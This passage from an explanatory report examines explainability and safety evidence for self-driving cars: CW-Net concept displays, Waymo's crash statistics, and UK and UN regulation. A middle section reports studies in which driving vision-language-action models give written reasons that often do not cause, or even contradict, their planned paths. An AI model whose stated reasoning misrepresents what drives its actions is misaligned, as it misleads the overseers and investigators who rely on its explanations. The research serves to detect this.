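On ordinary clips, the group shown CW-Net's explanations was noticeably worse at saying why the car was acting as it did. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in 80 studies. Kenny and colleagues report the effect as not significant because they applied a stricter threshold to allow for making several comparisons. That is good statistical practice, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the display is harmless in ordinary conditions, which make up most driving.

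Another weakness of the Las Vegas clips is that the planner wasn't controlling the car. For safety, a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background, a detail that Tomov's account leaves out. The researchers then picked moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's mistakes on the track, so participants were explaining and predicting human driving.

### Understanding, prediction and intervention

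The studies provide fairly good evidence that explanations can correct a person's mental model of how the car works. The evidence that explanations help people predict failures is weaker. Participants first watched the car do something and then predicted how a change would affect its behavior. A supervising driver has to foresee failures the car hasn't yet shown, which is harder.

Neither study measured whether drivers intervened in time. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. The driver on the track chose lower speeds, but over a series of tests and before switching the system on. In traffic, a driver would have to read the display, understand it and act within seconds. The takeover experiments described earlier show that drivers can react quickly but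 still react poorly.

According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must avoid distracting them. At 30 mph, a car travels about 27 metres during a two-second glance at a dashboard.

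The percentages are also harder to interpret than they look. In the Las Vegas study, the researchers treated "approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 50 per cent, but "close to another vehicle" only above 94 per cent, so a reading of 80 per cent would count for the first but not the second. A driver would have to remember a separate threshold for each concept, and would often see concepts that didn't apply.

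A display like this could have shown Uber's operator in Tempe that the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. But the operator would have had to look away from the road, where Herzberg was crossing, to read it. A warning sound would probably have been more useful.

CW-Net also can't explain a problem it has no concept for. The researchers tested only four of its concepts in detail, and adding more requires labelled training data. If the object-detection software misses a pedestrian in fog, the planner receives no data about the pedestrian, and the dashboard can't show why.

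For now, CW-Net is more useful to test drivers and engineers than to car owners, because a test team can stop, remove the cone and try again. In EASA's terms, this use is closer to development explainability than to operational explainability, which has to help someone while the vehicle is moving.

### Cars that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short explanation of the scene in ordinary sentences and then output a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes a "chain of causation", linking something it has detected to a driving decision. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward reasons that matched the planned path, and reports that this improved consistency between the two by 37 per cent. The model took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests, so written reasoning can be fast enough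 for driving.

A sentence is easier to understand than a set of percentages, but the car's planned path may not depend on it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information, partly because writing out the reasoning first takes too long. Even when the text does feed into the path, the model can largely ignore it because it also has the images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found signs of this in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. When given partly falsified written information, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false information.

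Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its driving by replacing them and keeping everything else the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*. They found that the path planned by a model called ORION responded to the text of its explanations but not to the meaning, even though ORION had seemed the most trustworthy model because its words and actions usually agreed. One of its explanations for braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

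Alpamayo 1.5, a later NVIDIA model, did respond to the meaning of the text. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it a written reason to brake for a nonexistent car, it travelled 20 metres less in six seconds on an empty road. They caution that the simulator's images were unlike those in its training data, which probably made the model depend more on the text than it would on a real road.

The link between the reasoning and the car's planned path was weaker on recordings of real driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues rewrote the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right" (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). This moved the end of the planned path about 2 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking out the cameras moved it by more than 9 metres.

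Manalu and colleagues also checked the model's unedited statements. In 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision was to move left or right, its path ended on that side only 71 times, no better than chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right. The path of another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated decision in 187 of 202 scenes, but deleting its reasoning changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did. AutoVLA's statements and paths may agree mainly because both depend on the same images and navigation instructions.

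The researchers then edited the images to remove objects that the models had given as reasons. The new explanations stopped mentioning the missing objects, but the planned paths didn't always match the new explanations. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 switched its explanation from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but planned almost the same path.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The models that answered best were not generally the ones that planned the most accurate paths. The researchers also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for a single scene, and its path did not change. A result from one scene can't outweigh the other experiments, but it fits the pattern that the written reasoning has little influence on the path when the images are clear.

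Training may strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its driving. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo R1, and they attribute the difference to the later model's reinforcement learning. The later model also had more training data and a stronger language model, so the cause is uncertain. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which rewards a planner for faithful reasoning as well as for an accurate path. Another AI model judges the result, but this can only show whether the words match the action, not whether they caused it.

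CW-Net avoids part of this problem because the planner's choice has to pass through the concepts, although their labels may be wrong. A written explanation may be clear, but the car might have done the same thing without it. Crash investigators therefore couldn't rely on a logged sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" without replaying the scene with that sentence changed to see whether the car still slowed.

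## Waymo and the evidence for removing the driver

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs SAE Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so it can't rely on a driver to catch the software's mistakes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which is enough to test whether a good record can replace human supervision.

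### From test drivers to empty seats

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, with test drivers who took over when the software went wrong. In 2017 it started running some cars in Arizona with the driver's seat empty, and in 2020 it opened these rides to the public there. In its first million miles without a human driver, which it calls "rider-only" miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

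A million miles of driving is too little to judge safety. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses would have about four injury crashes in that distance, and only a one-in-five chance of a crash causing serious injury. Waymo therefore had to remove the driver before its crash record could justify doing so. It relied instead on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

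Waymo says the goal of its safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down the hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new software release against them. It also compares the software's responses in emergencies with those of a model driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. In another study, Waymo's researchers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

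The 82 per cent result is more informative, because a car that obeys the speed limit and has no drunk driver will avoid starting many fatal crashes. But crashes caused by people can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

### What remote staff can do

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can request help from a remote assistance agent. The agent can answer questions or direct the car to a safe place, but the car still steers and brakes itself. An agent can do little about a sudden hazard, since a car at 17 mph travels about 15 metres in two seconds. The agent also can't correct a mistake if the car registers high confidence and doesn't request help.

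On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It sent an agent in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

The car had stopped correctly, but the remote agent who was supposed to help gave it the wrong answer. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The audit is reassuring about procedures, but a regulator would also want to know how often agents give wrong answers and whether the car can reject an answer that conflicts with what its cameras detect.

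### The crash record

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file on crashes involving automated cars, including minor ones. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in 2025 by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025. They divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK consultation, cites their finding of 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes.

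Waymo has since applied the same method to its data up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
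| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are rough, since they allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact. Chance can't plausibly explain any of these reductions, even the one based on three serious crashes.

The counts include crashes that Waymo's cars did nothing to cause. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Including them is sensible because blame is often disputed, and a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a crash without being legally at fault.

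### How fair the human benchmark is

Human drivers crash more often on some streets than on others, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its own cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area).

Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark adjusted to match is five. A Waymo rate of four would then be better than the human rate on the same streets, although worse than the human average for the city.

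This adjustment matters a lot in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The city accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. If San Francisco's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters.

Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82, so the finding of a reduction doesn't depend on either adjustment being exactly right.

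The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, and it leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo's taxis carry nobody between trips, which lowers their injury rate, although the similar reduction in airbag deployments suggests this effect is small. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

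*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among all companies' driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage figures. If driverless cars reduce one type of crash by more than they reduce crashes overall, that type makes up a smaller share of their crashes. The findings agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. In Waymo's own counts, intersection collisions account for 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8 per cent of Waymo's, while front-to-rear collisions rise from 17 per cent to 48. Comparing the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

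Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, Andrew J. Hawkins reported in The Verge. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation, and Tesla's critics have had less data to work with. But Waymo supplies the mileage figures itself, its employees wrote the main papers, and crash reports leave out near misses and traffic violations.

### Deaths are still too rare

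Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. US drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 10 to 20 per cent chance of having at most one death over that distance. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

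Waymo has driven almost all of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that test requires no deaths over the whole distance. The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it.

### Failures that averages hide

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta. Austin's school district also reported repeated violations. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem, but the Austin car that received the wrong answer passed a bus the following month.

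None of this affects the table if nobody is hurt. Even if people had been hurt, the average would barely change. For example, if one mile in 10,000 involved a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars injured people ten times as often on those miles as human drivers do on an average mile, that would add about one crash to the 183.

Human drivers pass school buses too, and the NTSB found that five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. But Waymo's cars share software, so they may all repeat an error, whereas one person's mistake has little bearing on what the next driver does. A shared fault is also easier to correct once someone has found it.

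The Santa Monica crash on 23 January raises a different problem with comparing driverless cars and human drivers. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). An impact at 14 mph has about five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

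If Waymo's model is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But the comparison starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph. Children were arriving at school, a crossing guard was on duty and parked cars blocked the view, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

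In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so even an excellent record there is little evidence of how the cars handle a closed motorway ramp.

The cars in a fleet can also fail at the same time. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that cannot determine how to proceed, but dozens of stopped cars can block an ambulance, and a remote team may not be able to respond to them all quickly.

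### What a software update does to old evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Only miles driven by the current version are direct evidence about that version. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse, and it points out that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it could hide a bad update.

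Waymo's fleet drives about 16 million miles a month and, at its usual rate, would have 11 injury crashes. If a software update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about 22, and Waymo would probably notice. Serious crashes are much harder to monitor because the fleet usually has only one every 90 million miles, or about every five months. A newer version of the software might replace a faulty one before anyone could detect a change in the rate of serious crashes.

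Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles and the same reduction at 271 million, so the software versions used for the last 100 million miles can't have been much worse on average than earlier ones. Waymo also tests each release before using it. This record therefore supports some confidence in the company's process for approving software, but it doesn't directly measure the latest release.

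Moving to new places raises a similar question. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* examines, from an insurer's point of view, how much past mileage should count when operating conditions change. Twenty million miles in Austin should count for a lot in a similar city, but for much less in one with heavy snow.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024)). The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall. Ministers will use them to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and to review the fleet's performance every year.

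Waymo's crash comparison uses the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A careful and competent driver is safer than that average. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as average drivers, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 64 per cent. That would still be a large improvement, but nobody has good figures for how far careful drivers travel and how often they crash.

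In its June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport rejected a numerical target. It argued that small British trials would produce too little data, that crash rates vary by road type, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft instead sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

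Judging behaviour has an advantage, because an examiner can fail a car for passing a school bus even if no child is hurt. But a car may behave well in every test and still make a mistake in a situation that nobody thought to include. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence also told the Department for Transport that the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases. Others wanted a new authorisation after major changes, which would address the problem of software updates.

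The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), so the draft doesn't yet have legal force.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving that share the same technical requirements. One is a UN regulation that binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and the UK. The other is a global technical regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

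The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, Regulation No. 185, to member countries on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so 13 countries would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous. Even once in force, the regulation won't automatically allow driverless cars onto public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

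Like the British Act, the regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must do four main things:

- Run a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards, which auditors check.
- Write a safety case and submit it to the authority.
- Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
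- Monitor the vehicles in service, investigate safety problems and report them to the authority.

According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft template by the law firm Sidley, finds no numerical performance requirements. For example, the draft says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but gives no acceptable collision rate. Aviation, by contrast, has a target rate for each severity of failure.

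This flexibility lets one regulation cover both a motorway system and a city taxi, but authorities could reach different decisions about similar evidence. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Manufacturers could compare the system with a model driver, as Waymo does, or assess its behaviour, as Britain plans to.

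The forum postponed work on some of the problems in Waymo's record. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance among the subjects missing from the first version, and system updates among those needing further work. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which would cover events like the San Francisco power cut.

### What the law asks for instead of explanations

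The British draft doesn't require a manufacturer to explain individual driving decisions. The Department for Transport considered making explainability one of its principles but concluded that it would be better handled elsewhere in the regulatory system. Sidley's account of the draft UN template doesn't mention such a duty either. Under both drafts, the manufacturer would instead have to justify the system as a whole before it enters service and supply data on its behaviour afterwards.

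The UN rules require a data recorder for safety-related events. Under the draft template, investigators must be able to retrieve the records in a standard format, and the manufacturer must help interpret them. Such records can explain a good deal. In Austin, the software's question and the agent's answer showed why the car drove on, but not why the software needed an agent to determine whether a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms had its signals on.
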